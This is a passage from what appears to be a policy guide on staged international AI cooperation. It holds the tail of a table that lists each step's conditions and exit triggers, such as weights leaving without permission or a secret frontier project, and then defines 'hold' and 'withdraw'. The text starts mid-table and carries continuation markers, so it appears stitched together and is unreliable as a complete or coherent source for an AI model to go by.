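| Small joint laboratory | It has settled a serious dispute and stopped a run at either side's request | Staff can't get visas or licences | Weights leave without permission |
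| Shared frontier development | Independent assessors put the chance of holding above the minimum, 58% in the linked model | An outside model matches the project's best, or inspectors lose access for a month | There is strong evidence of a secret frontier project |

Before the last step, an official should also check that the response window is long enough. If it isn't, the country shouldn't sign, however well the earlier steps went.

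"Hold" means continuing the current step without starting a harder one, and setting a date for the next review. "Withdraw" means leaving the current step, but not necessarily the earlier ones. A government that discovered a secret training run would have good reason to leave the joint project and resume its own frontier work, but it should keep the incident channel open, because two countries that have just started racing again are more likely to need it.
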